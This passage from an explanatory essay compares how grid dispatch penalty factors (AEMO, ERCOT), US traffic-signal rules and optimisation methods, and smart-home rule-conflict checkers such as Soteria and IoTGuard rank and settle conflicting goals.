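Under a strict priority order, dispatch software would never disconnect a customer to preserve reserve, no matter how much. But the software adds up the penalties for all the limits it breaks, so it gives the same result only if the gaps between the penalty factors are wide enough.

A plant that provides "raise" reserves, which correct a shortage of power, must run below a certain output so that it has room to increase. Going above that output to supply customers can cost the grid all five raise reserves from that plant. Their factors add up to

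10 + 9 + 8 + 6 + 4 = 37.

Suppose supplying one more megawatt to customers means losing a megawatt of each of the five reserves at each of several plants. With four plants, the combined factor is 4 × 37 = 148, just under the 150 for supply to customers, so the software gives up the reserves, as AEMO intends. With five plants, the factor is 185, so the software would disconnect customers first.

The one-second reserve makes the grid safer, but adding it to the schedule in 2023 narrowed the margin that keeps customers ahead of reserves. Without it, the sum is 28, and a factor of 150 is enough for five plants. In February 2024 AEMO updated the schedule's explanation to cover up to four plants, citing the new fast reserves.

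The same arithmetic applies to other limits. Each secure stability limit has a factor of 35, so breaking four of them by a megawatt each carries a smaller penalty than disconnecting a megawatt of customers, but breaking five carries a larger one. The factor for the output range within which a plant can provide reserves is 70, so the software would break two of these limits by a megawatt each before disconnecting a megawatt of customers, but not three.

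Some factors are high only because they have to exceed the sum of other factors. When AEMO directs a plant to run for system security, the direction has to override both the fixed output that the owner entered (factor 380) and the maximum that the owner declared available (370). Those factors add up to 750, so the direction has a factor of 755. The start-up profile of a fast-starting plant has to override the direction and the declared maximum together. Their factors add up to 1,125, so the profile has a factor of 1,130.

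Limits that apply during mandatory restrictions on electricity use have factors between 12 and 25. Each is higher than any single reserve's factor, but the factors for several reserves could add up to more. AEMO accepted this possibility to keep the factors small. It reasons that mandatory restrictions usually come when demand is high, while the need to run plants harder for extra reserve usually arises when demand is low.

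Making every gap between factors very large would protect the order, but it could cause numerical problems because software stores numbers with limited precision. The largest factor in the schedule is already more than a billion times the smallest.

Western Australia has a separate grid, which AEMO also runs, with its own dispatch software and penalties. AEMO's *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm* records three changes to those penalties within five weeks in 2025. On 30 October, AEMO changed six penalties because the software was breaking limits related to the largest sudden failure the grid should be able to survive. On 5 November, it changed other penalties because the software was switching off plants that it should have kept running at their minimum output. On 4 December, it adjusted two of the November penalties again, to deal with rare cases in which one failure would affect several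 plants, and returned four of the October penalties to their earlier values. AEMO does not say that the October change caused the later problems, but restoring those four values alongside a new fix is what one would expect if penalties are hard to adjust one at a time.

### Penalties that do work as prices

A few factors in the eastern schedule are deliberately below 1, which allows the software to weigh the limit against ordinary offers.

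One applies when a transmission line is about to go out of service for planned work and AEMO has to reduce the flow on it beforehand. Reducing it quickly is useful but can cause a price spike. The factor for the fast reduction is

factor = min{1, max(|V| / cap, 0.0002)},

where V is the latest forecast of the outage limit's shadow price, the saving from loosening the limit by one megawatt. If V is $464, the factor is 464 / 23,200 = 0.02. The software then reduces the flow early wherever it can do so for less than $464 per megawatt, and otherwise waits. A second, slower schedule for the reduction has a factor of 26, so the flow still falls in time whatever the effect on prices. Here the lower penalty really does state how much AEMO is willing to spend on speed.

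The smallest fixed factor, one millionth, breaks ties between offers at the same price. At the current cap it is worth about 2 cents per megawatt, too little to affect any other decision. If two generators in the same region offer 100 and 50 megawatts at the same price and the software has to dispatch 90, it takes 60 from the first and 30 from the second. By default, AEMO applies this rule only to energy. For tied reserve offers, the split depends on how the software happens to reach its solution.

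### Keeping penalties out of the electricity price

The price in each region is the cost of supplying one more megawatt there. When the software breaks a limit, the penalty can enter that price. In AEMO's two-region example, an extra megawatt for Region 2 has to come from the $50 plant over a line that is already overloaded, so the price is

$50 + 30 × $14,200 = $426,050 per megawatt-hour.

AEMO does not charge this price. It reruns the calculation with the line's limit raised from 150 to 200.01 megawatts, slightly more than the line is already carrying. The overload no longer counts as a violation, and the next megawatt comes from the local plant at $60. Generators follow the output targets from the first run and receive the price from the second.

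AEMO's reason is that only offers and bids should set prices. This makes sense for a penalty of $426,000, which exists to rank limits and which no generator has asked for. But after the rerun, the price no longer shows any scarcity. Region 2 can meet its demand only by overloading a line, yet someone deciding where to build a battery would see an ordinary price of $60. When AEMO has ordered load shedding (disconnecting customers), however, its dispatch procedure provides for overriding the price with the market cap.

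### How often limits yield

A schedule gives the order in which limits should yield, but not how often they do. For Western Australia, AEMO publishes quarterly counts. AEMO's *WEM Relaxed Constraints* (2025) covers April to June 2025:

| Type of limit | April | May | June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast a plant can raise its output | 4,261 | 4,467 | 89 | 8,817 |
| Network limits | 146 | 21 | 34 | 201 |
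| Minimum output for plants providing reserves and similar services | 36 | 22 | 42 | 100 |
| Other security and reliability limits | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All types | 4,451 | 4,511 | 165 | 9,127 |

The software met every limit in 18,276 of the quarter's 26,208 five-minute intervals, or 70%. In most of the others, it relaxed only one limit.

Almost 97% of the relaxations involved how fast a plant could raise its output. Relaxing that limit in software does not make the plant any faster, so the plant will probably reach its target late. The 30% figure therefore does not show that the grid was in danger 30% of the time. In these counts, a breach of 0.1 megawatts also counts the same as one of 100, and a single problem that lasts an hour can count 12 times.

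Ramping breaches fell from 4,467 in May to 89 in June. AEMO gives no cause, but the drop looks more like the end of one recurring fault than a change in how the whole grid behaved. The 201 network relaxations are more informative about security, but a reader would need to know which lines were involved and how far the flow exceeded each limit to judge how serious they were.

### Texas puts more of the trade-off into prices

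ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, also decides when its dispatch software may exceed a network limit. It caps the limit's shadow price, and this cap is the most the software may spend to relieve an overloaded line by one megawatt.

Suppose the cap is $4,000 and relieving the line by one megawatt requires moving 10 megawatts of generation from a cheap plant to an expensive one. If the expensive plant costs $300 more per megawatt-hour, the relief costs $3,000 and the software keeps the line within its limit. If it costs $500 more, the relief costs $5,000 and the software lets the line exceed its limit, even though a solution that met every limit was available. AEMO's much higher penalties are meant to prevent this.

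ERCOT's actual caps are in the thousands of dollars, and they can affect the prices that generators receive and customers' suppliers pay. High prices behind an overloaded line reward plants that can relieve it and encourage new ones to locate there. But if no available plant can relieve the line, a high price only transfers money until someone builds new equipment. ERCOT calls such limits "irresolvable" and can apply a lower cap to them.

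On 5 December 2025, ERCOT began choosing energy and reserves together in its real-time dispatch, as AEMO already did. Before then, it had bought most reserves a day ahead, and the real-time calculation chose only energy. The new calculation uses demand curves for reserves, in which each additional block is worth less than the last. For example, the first 1,000 megawatts might be worth $5,000 per megawatt-hour, the next 1,000 $500 and the third 1,000 $50. If using some of that capacity for energy would save $200 per megawatt-hour, the software releases the third block and keeps the first two.

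AEMO's software, by contrast, has fixed reserve requirements and gives up reserve only when no offers at any price can meet them. Software that uses a demand curve gives up some reserve much earlier, at ordinary prices, and does so less readily as less remains. This avoids spending large sums on the last megawatt of a generous reserve, but the prices in the curve have to be defensible as estimates of what reserve is worth, not just in the right order.

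Savings estimates made before the launch are forecasts. To measure the actual savings, analysts would have to compare what Texas has paid since December 2025 with what the old method would have cost under the same weather, demand and fuel prices.

### Emissions as a price or a limit

None of the 50 constraint types in AEMO's 2024 schedule is a limit on emissions. Emissions can still affect dispatch if generators have to pay for them and include that cost in their offers. For example, a coal plant might cost $30 and emit 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, while a gas plant costs $50 and emits 0.4 tonnes. With no carbon price, the coal plant runs first. At $40 per tonne both cost $66, and above that price the software dispatches the gas plant first without needing any emissions data.

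The alternative to a carbon price is a limit on total emissions. As with the thermostat's weight and limit, the two approaches can lead to the same dispatch until conditions change. If the wind drops for a month, a fixed carbon price lets emissions rise, while a fixed limit makes electricity more expensive.

An annual limit is also hard to apply in software that plans five minutes at a time, because someone has to decide how much of the year's allowance to use each day. The limit would need a place in the ranking too. With a factor of 3, the software would exceed the emissions limit before giving up any reserve, while with a factor of 200 it would disconnect customers to stay within the limit.

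### What operators decide outside the schedule

AEMO can change the order while the grid is running. Its relaxation procedure lets it replace the published factors if it thinks this is necessary to resolve unreasonable dispatch results. It must notify the market, but may do so after the change. It can also raise the factor on loss-making trade between regions above the default of 2 if the losses continue, provided this does not endanger security.

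AEMO also changes the schedule over time. A market notice from AEMO, included in *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (McArdle, 2025), announces a new constraint for "minimum system load" with a factor of 3, effective 19 September 2025. Minimum system load is a concern on mild, sunny days, when rooftop solar panels can meet so much of the demand that too little remains for the large plants that keep the grid stable. On the 2024 scale, a factor of 3 means that dispatch software gives up the new constraint after the limit on trading losses but before any reserve. The notice does not define what the constraint requires, so its effect is less clear than its rank. AEMO's *Policy and process documentation* lists a newer edition of the schedule, dated 2 December 2025, so other factors may have changed too. New rules on security services took effect that day, and AEMO's *Security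 Enablement Procedures consultation* (2025) had included the schedule among the documents to amend for them.

Much of the response to minimum load happens outside the ranking. AEMO's *Directions to SA Generators* lists orders to market participants in South Australia on six days in November and December 2025. For the more serious forecasts in Victoria, AEMO starts at 7 a.m. by directing batteries in Victoria and South Australia to make their full capacity available. It then applies constraints that discharge them to an agreed minimum by 9 a.m. This leaves room to store solar power later in the day but overrides the battery owners' plans for their stored energy that morning.

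AEMC (2026) is consulting on ways to reduce the need for such interventions. One proposal, from the Reliability Panel, would set the wholesale price for everyone in the region at the market floor, currently −$1,000 per megawatt-hour, when the operator expects too little demand for secure operation. Generators would then have to pay to keep producing, and batteries and factories would be paid to consume. An alternative from the CEC, a renewable-energy industry group, would create a new service and pay only the batteries and other flexible users that agree to provide it.

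## Published traffic rules: who gets the green when demands conflict

Road authorities put much of their ranking of goals into words, whereas grid operators express theirs as penalty prices. In the United States the main text is the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD), which the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes and the states adopt, sometimes with changes. The 11th edition dates from December 2023, and WisDOT's *Highway Traffic Signals* is Wisconsin's version of the manual's signal chapters.

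The manual sorts its rules by strength. A Standard ("shall") is binding and works as a hard limit. Guidance ("should") is a recommendation that engineers can depart from for good reason, and an Option ("may") is a permission. Guidance resembles a soft limit with no set penalty, because the manual does not state how much delay would justify a departure.

### From one green to the next

A signal gives green to one phase after another, and the time to go through them all once is the *cycle length*. The signal shows yellow between conflicting phases to warn drivers that their green is ending. A *red clearance interval* usually follows, when drivers on both streets face a red while the last vehicles leave the junction. Pedestrians have a WALK interval, when they may start to cross, and then a *pedestrian change interval*, when a flashing hand means they may finish crossing but not start.

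The manual recommends a yellow of 3 to 6 seconds, with longer times on faster roads. Within one timing plan, the controller may not vary the yellow from cycle to cycle. It also may not shorten the red clearance, except in some left-turn sequences, but it may lengthen the red clearance when a detector predicts that a driver is about to run the red. An adaptive signal can therefore move green time from one street to another, but it can't take time from the yellow or the red clearance to do so.

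A Standard also bans flashing greens and countdowns that warn drivers of the coming yellow. Research has found that these displays increase crashes.

### When the signal itself fails

These rules protect people only if the equipment works. An interlock called the *conflict monitor* sets a faulty signal flashing. The manual requires the flasher to be independent of the controller and to keep working even if someone switches off or removes the controller, the monitor or both. A technician can then replace a faulty controller while the flashing lights still give drivers some instruction.

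In flashing operation, the main street usually has flashing yellow, which lets drivers proceed with caution, and the side street has flashing red, which requires them to stop first. The alternative is flashing red on every approach.

The conflict monitor is exempt from the rule that a yellow must follow every green. When engineers schedule flashing for quiet hours, drivers must see a steady yellow between green and red. But the monitor can trigger flashing at any moment, and Florida's transport department, FDOT, requires that change to be immediate, with no clearance interval, so a driver's green may turn straight into flashing red. This is dangerous, but less dangerous than leaving the light green for two conflicting streams of traffic for several more seconds.

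### The order of vehicles

Some vehicles can alter the normal sequence. *Pre-emption* interrupts it, typically for trains, boats at opening bridges and emergency vehicles. *Signal priority* only adjusts it, for example by holding a green for a few more seconds until a bus has passed. Where a signal responds to several kinds of vehicle, the manual recommends this order:

1. Trains
2. Boats
3. Fire engines and ambulances
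4. Police vehicles
5. Light rail
6. Buses

Ordinary traffic ranks below all of these because it cannot request special treatment. Pedestrians and cyclists are not on the list either.

The manual ranks vehicles by importance or by how hard they are to stop. A train carrying gravel goes ahead of an ambulance carrying a patient because the train can't stop in time. A police car ranks above a tram with 150 passengers, even though the tram generally takes longer to stop, presumably because the police car's journey may be more urgent.

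This is a priority order, so the number of people aboard makes no difference. If a police car and a full bus request conflicting greens, the police car gets the green even if it carries only one officer. But the order is only Guidance, and a state can make part of it firmer. In Texas, railroad pre-emption always overrides emergency-vehicle pre-emption, according to the state's transport department, TxDOT.

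A train has priority over road traffic, but when one approaches a crossing beside a junction, the signal may first give a green to cars queuing across the tracks so that they can get off them. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) gives light rail vehicles the right of way over other road users where roads cross tracks on a separate alignment, but not at junctions where the vehicles run in mixed traffic.

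### Whose clearance time pre-emption may cut

When a signal enters pre-emption, the controller may not shorten or omit the yellow or the red clearance that follows it. The only exception is when the same signal face will return to green. The controller may then skip the red clearance after the yellow, which does not release any conflicting traffic. The controller may shorten or omit both the WALK and the pedestrian change interval.

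A person walking at the usual design speed of 3.5 feet per second needs 20 seconds to cross a 70-foot street. Suppose someone steps off the kerb just before the flashing hand appears, and 5 seconds later a fire engine's request ends the pedestrian change interval. Vehicles travelling alongside the pedestrian then get a 4-second yellow and a 2-second red clearance. When the fire engine's street gets its green, the pedestrian has been walking for 11 seconds and still has 31.5 feet to go.

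The National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, which advises FHWA, argued against this permission in *Shortening or omitting a pedestrian change interval when transitioning into preemption* (2013). It accepted that a signal sometimes has to cut a crossing short for a train or a boat. But fire engines and buses can slow down, stop or steer around someone. The committee was less worried about the fire engine's driver, who is trained to watch for pedestrians, than about ordinary drivers beside it. They see a green light, assume that nobody is still crossing, and may not know that an emergency vehicle has changed the signal. The people most at risk are those who walk slowly, deaf people who cannot hear the siren, and blind people who cannot see where the vehicle is.

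The committee would still have let the controller end a WALK early, so an emergency vehicle would have waited only for the pedestrian change interval, which is 15 more seconds in the example.

FHWA proposed a similar restriction for emergency vehicles but later dropped it, and explained why in the Federal Register (2023). Supporters again cited the danger to people caught halfway across the road. Opponents replied that the delay would make pre-emption much less useful, or useless, especially in congestion. Others wanted the ban to cover trains and boats too. FHWA concluded that it had "insufficient data" on the size of these problems and kept the permission.

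Even with data missing, that decision favored one group's safety over another's. The existing rule puts pedestrians at risk, while the proposal would have delayed care for a patient in an ambulance or help for people in a burning house. Either could kill someone. To compare them, researchers would need to know how often pre-emption happens while someone is in the road, how often a collision follows, and how many seconds emergency crews would lose under the proposal.

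Earlier detection could remove much of the conflict. A fire engine at 35 mph covers about 51 feet per second. If its request reaches the signal when the engine is 1,350 feet away, the controller has 26 seconds, enough for the 20-second crossing and the 6 seconds of vehicle clearance. In heavy traffic the arrival time is harder to predict, so a request made that early could hold the other street at red longer than necessary.

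The permission is an Option, so a city may still protect the full crossing time. It has probably not changed since 2023. Revision 1 of the manual took effect on 5 March 2026, and the Federal Register (2026) describes its contents as minor technical corrections and editorial changes, which are unlikely to include a new ban. However, NCUTCD's *2024 Midyear Meeting* (2024) records a presentation by the advisory committee's pedestrian group on changing the rules for entering pre-emption and priority.

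At Great Britain's puffin crossings, sensors detect people who are still in the road and extend the red light for drivers, up to a maximum. This gives slow walkers more time without making drivers wait the full period when people cross quickly. The yellow light lasts 3 seconds everywhere in Great Britain, whereas US engineers set its length to suit the speed of the road.

### One junction at four cycle lengths

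Within these limits, engineers still have to choose how long each cycle lasts. A short cycle wastes much of its time on changes between phases, while a long one leaves people waiting through long reds. In 1958 F. V. Webster, of Britain's Road Research Laboratory, published a formula for the cycle that roughly minimises average vehicle delay:

C₀ = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

L is the lost time per cycle, the seconds when traffic is stopping, clearing or starting up. For each phase, engineers divide the number of vehicles arriving in the busiest lane by the number that could leave that lane if its light stayed green. Y is the sum of these ratios.

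In an invented example, two one-way streets with one traffic lane each meet at a junction. The busier street carries 720 vehicles an hour and the quieter one 540. Each lane could discharge 1,800 an hour, so Y = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. With 10 seconds of lost time, C₀ = 20 / 0.3, or about 67 seconds.

Webster also gave an approximate formula for the average delay per vehicle:

d = 0.9 × [C(1 − λ)² / (2(1 − λx)) + x² / (2q(1 − x))]

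Here λ is the street's share of green, q is its arrivals per second, and x is the proportion of its capacity in use. The first term is the delay if vehicles arrived evenly, and the second adds the delay caused by random bunching.

For people on foot, suppose each street has a 7-second WALK once per cycle and people arrive at random. Their average wait is (C − 7)² / 2C, and the longest is C − 7. If the green is split so that both streets use the same proportion of their capacity, the results are:

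| Cycle | Vehicles it can serve per hour | Average vehicle delay | Average wait on foot | Longest wait on foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 s | 1,440 | 28 s | 18 s | 43 s |
| 67 s | 1,531 | 25 s | 27 s | 60 s |
| 90 s | 1,600 | 26 s | 38 s | 83 s |
| 120 s | 1,650 | 30 s | 53 s | 113 s |

Lengthening the signal cycle from 67 to 120 seconds raises vehicle capacity by 8% and doubles pedestrians' average wait. At the present demand of 1,260 vehicles an hour, it also makes drivers wait longer. But if demand rose to 1,600 at rush hour, the queue would keep growing with a 67-second cycle, while a 120-second cycle would have barely enough capacity for all the vehicles. This is why engineers often lengthen cycles when roads are busy.

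### Counting people

The 67-second cycle is best for vehicles. Suppose each vehicle carries 1.2 people on average and 1,500 people an hour cross on foot. The 67-second cycle then produces 21.6 person-hours of waiting per hour, while the 50-second cycle produces 19.5. Counting pedestrians changes the result because Webster's formula has no term for them. With fewer than about 570 pedestrians an hour, the 67-second cycle would produce less total waiting than the 50-second one.

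The time pedestrians need to cross limits how short the signal cycle can be. If both streets are 35 feet wide, with parking and bike lanes, a 7-second WALK signal and a 10-second crossing take 17 seconds, which just fits into the quieter street's green in a 50-second cycle. If both were 70 feet wide, each phase would need 27 seconds and the cycle would have to last at least 64. Wider roads therefore tend to make people wait longer to cross.

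Adding up everyone's waiting time also assumes that a second of waiting is equally bad for each person. Drivers wait seated and sheltered, while pedestrians may be standing in the rain. An engineer who counted pedestrians' waiting time double would prefer the 50-second cycle even if only about 285 people crossed per hour.

### Coordinating many signals

When junctions are close together, the time lag between their greens matters as well as the cycle length. TRANSYT, a program that Dennis Robertson developed at the same British laboratory in the 1960s, models groups of vehicles as they move from one signal to the next. In outline, it minimises a performance index:

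PI = Σ (W·wᵢ·dᵢ + K·kᵢ·sᵢ)

For each stretch of road i, dᵢ is the delay and sᵢ is the number of stops. W and K are the general costs of delay and stops, and engineers can use wᵢ and kᵢ to give particular stretches more or less weight. The program makes small changes to the green times and lags and keeps the changes that lower the total.

Suppose one plan causes 30 vehicle-hours of delay and 4,000 stops, and another causes 32 vehicle-hours and 2,500 stops. If a vehicle-hour costs $20 and 100 stops cost $3, the plans cost $720 and $715, so the program selects the second. At $2 per 100 stops, they cost $680 and $690, so the program selects the first, even though the second might burn less fuel because fewer vehicles have to accelerate from a standstill. Engineers can also weight individual stretches of road to account for the number of people, for example by giving a bus lane more weight because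 each bus carries more passengers.

TRANSYT produces fixed plans from past traffic counts. SCOOT, a later British system, uses similar modelling on live traffic data. Detectors well before the stop line count approaching vehicles, and a computer predicts the queues and adjusts the green times, the lags between signals and the cycle length in small steps. The small steps keep one odd reading from disrupting a whole district, but they slow the response to a sudden change.

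Australia's SCATS aims for equal saturation, which doesn't equalise waiting times. The invented junction follows the same rule. In its 67-second cycle, the busier street gets about 33 seconds of green and its drivers wait 22 seconds on average, while the quieter street gets 24 seconds of green and its drivers wait 29. If the quieter street carries most of the buses, their passengers have the longer wait unless engineers add some form of bus priority. Measuring how much delay such systems remove on real roads takes field trials.

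### Max-pressure control

A newer method, *max-pressure control*, lets each junction decide for itself from the queues around it. Leandros Tassiulas and Anthony Ephremides developed the underlying idea for radio networks in 1992, and Pravin Varaiya published a version for traffic signals in 2013. At each decision, the controller calculates the pressure of every phase and gives the green to the phase with the highest:

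pressure = Σ sᵢⱼ · (qᵢⱼ − Σₖ rⱼₖ·qⱼₖ)

The first sum covers every movement from road i to road j that the phase allows. Each movement has a queue qᵢⱼ and discharges at rate sᵢⱼ. The inner sum is the average queue on road j, weighted by the proportion rⱼₖ of vehicles that go on to each next road k.

For example, suppose 12 vehicles on the main road are waiting to enter a road that already has a queue of 8, while 6 on the side street are waiting to enter an empty road. With equal discharge rates of 1, the main road's pressure is 12 − 8 = 4 and the side street's is 6 − 0 = 6, so the side street gets the green despite its shorter queue. Releasing the main road's traffic would mostly move its queue to the next junction.

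Varaiya proved that max-pressure control keeps queues from growing without limit if any way of timing the signals could do so at the average level of demand. The method doesn't require the demand to be known in advance. The proof assumes that every road has room for an unlimited queue and that the queues, turning proportions and discharge rates are known. Real roads fill up, and a queue that reaches back through a junction can block traffic that would otherwise have a clear path.

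The guarantee covers average queues but doesn't limit how long any one person waits. If six cars an hour use a side street and each waits ten minutes, the average queue there is one car, so a network could meet the guarantee despite those long waits. The basic formula also omits pedestrians. Some learning controllers, which researchers have mostly tested in simulation, share these omissions because they use pressure as the score to improve.

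### Protecting goals the optimiser leaves out

One response is to reserve time for the neglected group before the optimiser divides the rest. A *leading pedestrian interval* starts the WALK a few seconds before the parallel vehicles get their green, so that turning drivers can see people already in the crossing. North Carolina's policy is to give pedestrians a head start of 3 to 7 seconds at new and upgraded signals, according to AASHTO's *New NCDOT Signal Policy Boosts Pedestrian Safety*. The California Traffic Control Devices Committee (2025) considered a draft Standard that would require a leading pedestrian interval at any traffic-actuated signal with pedestrian crossings that the state installs or replaces.

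The head start makes crossing safer but can lengthen the wait. If both streets at the invented junction get a 5-second head start, vehicles lose 10 more seconds per cycle, and the capacity of the 67-second cycle falls from 1,531 to 1,263, only three more than the number arriving. Webster's formula then gives a 117-second cycle. If the WALK still lasts 7 seconds, pedestrians' average wait rises from 27 seconds to 52. With a 3-second head start, the formula gives a 97-second cycle and the average wait is 42 seconds. An engineer who wants both the head start and short waits has to accept longer vehicle queues or find a way to reduce traffic.

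*Conditional bus priority* holds a green light for a bus only if the bus is running late. Suppose holding the green for 8 seconds saves a bus from waiting 40 seconds but makes 12 cars on the cross street wait 8 seconds longer. Counted by vehicle, this saves 40 seconds and adds 96 seconds of delay. With 40 people on the bus and 1.2 in each car, it saves 1,600 person-seconds and adds 115. An early bus, however, may have to wait at the next stop to get back on schedule, in which case holding the green delays cross traffic without saving the bus passengers any time.

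The manual also limits priority. A bus request may not shorten the pedestrian change interval, so a bus has to wait for someone who is halfway across, though a fire engine doesn't. The request also may not cut the WALK below its normal minimum. It may skip the WALK while parallel traffic gets a green only if pedestrians have their own phase.

If a maximum-wait rule limits waits on foot to 60 seconds, the invented junction's cycle can last at most 67 seconds with one WALK per cycle. A 45-second limit reduces that to 52 seconds. With max-pressure control, designers can add a rule that serves any phase after a set time, however low its pressure. This takes green time from longer queues, so the original throughput proof may no longer apply.

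The *Pedestrian Signal Operations Guidelines* of Bellevue, Washington, describe several less direct ways to serve pedestrians. With pedestrian recall, the WALK comes up every cycle even if nobody presses the button. With "rest in WALK", the signal keeps showing WALK until something else needs the time. Pedestrian reservice can give a second WALK in the same cycle, which helps most at junctions with several phases. At a junction with only two phases, serving each crossing twice has the same effect as halving the cycle length.

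### The dispute over vehicle delay

Engineers have good reasons to measure vehicle delay. Detectors already count vehicles, but they can't tell how many people are in a car, and pedestrian buttons often don't show how many people are waiting to cross. Long vehicle queues also harm people who aren't in cars, because they can trap a bus or an ambulance, or block the junction behind them.

Reducing the delay to drivers can make it easier to provide a crossing. The pedestrian hybrid beacon stops traffic with a red light and then flashes red, so that drivers can go once people have cleared their side. FHWA explained in the Federal Register that this shorter delay is the main reason the manual requires far fewer pedestrians to justify a beacon than a full signal.

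Critics object that choosing to minimise vehicle delay excludes pedestrians' time before the optimisation begins. The invented junction supports this objection, since its 67-second cycle is best only if pedestrians' delay is left out. Long waits also tempt pedestrians to cross against the signal, so the delay missing from the model can put them in danger.

Better counting would not remove the whole problem, because few people cross a road that is frightening to cross, and a model that counts them fairly will still give them little weight. The same difficulty affects the *warrants*, the tests that engineers use to judge whether a place needs a signal at all. Some commenters on the 2023 edition complained that many agencies refuse to consider a signal where traffic volumes fall short, even if one would help. FHWA changed the numerical criteria from a Standard to Guidance so that engineers would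 also consider other factors. Opponents feared pressure to install costly signals in unsuitable places, and FHWA noted that a badly placed signal can make a junction more dangerous. Researchers are now studying latent demand, the people who would cross if the road were easier to cross.

The edition also lets engineers lower the pedestrian threshold for a hybrid beacon if at least 15% of the people crossing walk slower than 3.5 feet per second. They can lower it by up to half, so a threshold of 20 people an hour could drop to 10.

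## Analysis of home automation: finding and settling conflicting rules

Road authorities and grid operators publish at least part of how they rank their goals. A home has no such document, and usually nobody ranks its trigger-action rules. Researchers therefore treat all the rules in a home as one computer program and search it for conflicts, ideally before it runs.

### How rules collide

The simplest conflict is a pair of opposite commands to one device. *Rule Conflict Detection and Resolution Technology in Smart Home IoT* (Xia, 2026) gives the example of a garden sprinkler that one rule turns on when soil moisture is below 40% and another turns off when moisture is above 30%. At 35%, both rules apply. Swapping the two numbers removes the conflict. The sprinkler then turns on below 30% and off above 40%, and between those levels it stays as it was.

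Rules can also interfere through their effects on the room. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a case where one rule turns on a heater and a second opens a motorised window when the room gets warm. The open window cools the room, so the heater comes on again and the cycle repeats. Neither rule mentions the other's device, so someone reading them would notice the problem only by considering how heaters and windows affect the room's temperature.

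Other conflicts depend on where devices are and how they get their power. Marghalani and colleagues describe a robot vacuum that sets off the motion sensor in an entrance hall. One rule turns on a "someone is here" flag whenever that sensor detects movement, and another unlocks the front door in the daytime when the flag is on. The vacuum's daily run therefore unlocks an empty flat. In another of their examples, an energy-saving rule switches off a smart plug at night, which cuts power to the security camera.

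One rule can trigger another in a chain of several rules. *IOTGUARD* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel, 2019) describes an example in which the first rule switches lights on and off so that a house looks occupied while its owner is away. A second rule puts the house into "home" mode when the living-room light comes on. A third responds to home mode by turning on the heater and a slow cooker and unlocking the patio door, so a rule meant to deter burglars leaves the empty house unlocked.

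### Searching for a state that should never occur

The same three researchers had earlier built *Soteria*, a tool that searches for such problems automatically, and tested it on apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018). In one of their examples, one safety app opens a water valve to supply the sprinklers when there is a fire, and another shuts off the water when a sensor detects a leak.

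The tool first reads each app's code to find the devices the app uses, the events it responds to and the commands it sends. It then builds a *state model*, in which each state is one combination of device readings. The leak app has a sensor that is wet or dry and a valve that is open or closed, so it has four states. Adding the smoke detector doubles that to eight. Events move the home from one state to another, sometimes only under a condition, such as power use above a threshold.

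Next, someone has to state a property that should always hold. For the sprinklers it could be:

always (smoke → valve open)

A program called a model checker then explores every state the apps can reach. It either confirms the property or returns a sequence of events that breaks it:

| Event | Smoke | Leak sensor | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | Dry | Closed |
| Fire breaks out | Yes | Dry | Open |
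| Sprinkler water reaches the sensor | Yes | Wet | Closed |

In the last row the house is on fire and the sprinklers have no water. The model allows the sensor to become wet at any time, so the checker can find this sequence without any information about sprinklers wetting floors. But such a permissive model may also include sequences that could never happen in a real house. To identify the heater and window as a loop, a tool needs information about how each device affects the temperature.

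The number of states can grow quickly. A thermostat with 45 settings and a power meter with 100 levels have 4,500 combinations. Soteria reduces the number by tracing which values an app uses. If the app only sets the thermostat to 68 °F, the model needs only two thermostat states, 68 °F and everything else. On a laptop, building a 180-state model of an app took about 17 seconds, and checking a property took milliseconds.

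### What the first tools found

Celik and colleagues checked 65 SmartThings apps against 35 properties. Nine apps broke at least one property on their own. All nine came from the user community, and none were among the 35 apps that Samsung had reviewed. Official apps broke properties only in combination. The researchers examined 28 groups of apps, and three groups broke properties. In one group, the home's mode changed after movement stopped, which could switch off the security system and a smoke detector.

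The researchers confirmed by hand that every reported violation was in the code. To test for missed violations, they wrote 17 flawed apps with 20 known violations. Soteria found 17 of the 20 and raised one false alarm. Two of the flawed apps it missed involved leaked data and changing device permissions, which it was not built to check.

These results show that apps people could install together can conflict. They do not show what proportion of homes have a conflict, because the researchers chose the groups of apps. A violation can also be something the user wants. When the researchers asked about the flagged apps on a SmartThings forum, eight users replied. One liked an app that sounded an alarm when a flood sensor was dry, because it told him when to water his Christmas tree.

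Some properties on the list conflict with each other. The leak property requires the valve to close when the sensor detects water, so it and the sprinkler property cannot both hold during a fire. One property requires the door to be locked while a resident is asleep, and another requires it to be unlocked when there is smoke. If a fire starts while a resident is asleep, no set of rules can satisfy the whole list. A model checker can reveal these conflicts, but someone still has to resolve them, for example by deciding that escape comes before security, or by giving the sprinklers a separate water supply so that the valve no longer serves both purposes.

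*Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) describes HomeGuard, which compares each new SmartThings app with those already in the home and prompts the owner to make one decision at installation. *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2019) presents iRuler, which looks for security problems between rules. According to *A Survey of Analysis Methods for Security and Safety verification in IoT* (2022), iRuler combines a model of the rules with a model of how information flows between them.

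IoTGuard checks apps' commands while the home is running. It adds code to each app so that, before the app sends a command, a server in the home compares it with a set of safety policies and allows or blocks it. In the burglar example, it would block the command to unlock the patio door. In tests on 20 deliberately flawed apps, it caught all 12 policy violations. In a simulated home with 29 devices, it blocked 16 unsafe states caused by 11 of 65 published apps. The checks added about 17% to an app's running time.

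IoTGuard relies on the resident to settle direct contradictions. If one app opens a valve because of smoke and another closes it because of a leak, the resident must have specified which command to block. IoTGuard can also ask for approval when a violation occurs, but Celik and colleagues consider this less secure for people who don't understand the warnings. Asking would also be of little use if the resident is asleep or out when a fire starts.

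### SHACR and the physical home

SHACR, a system Marghalani and colleagues published in June 2026, adds the physical home to the analysis. It stores rooms, devices and rules in a *knowledge graph*, a network of items joined by labelled links. The most important links record physical effects, such as a heater raising the room's temperature, a plug powering a camera, or a vacuum setting off a motion sensor. A path from one rule to another through these links indicates a possible conflict.

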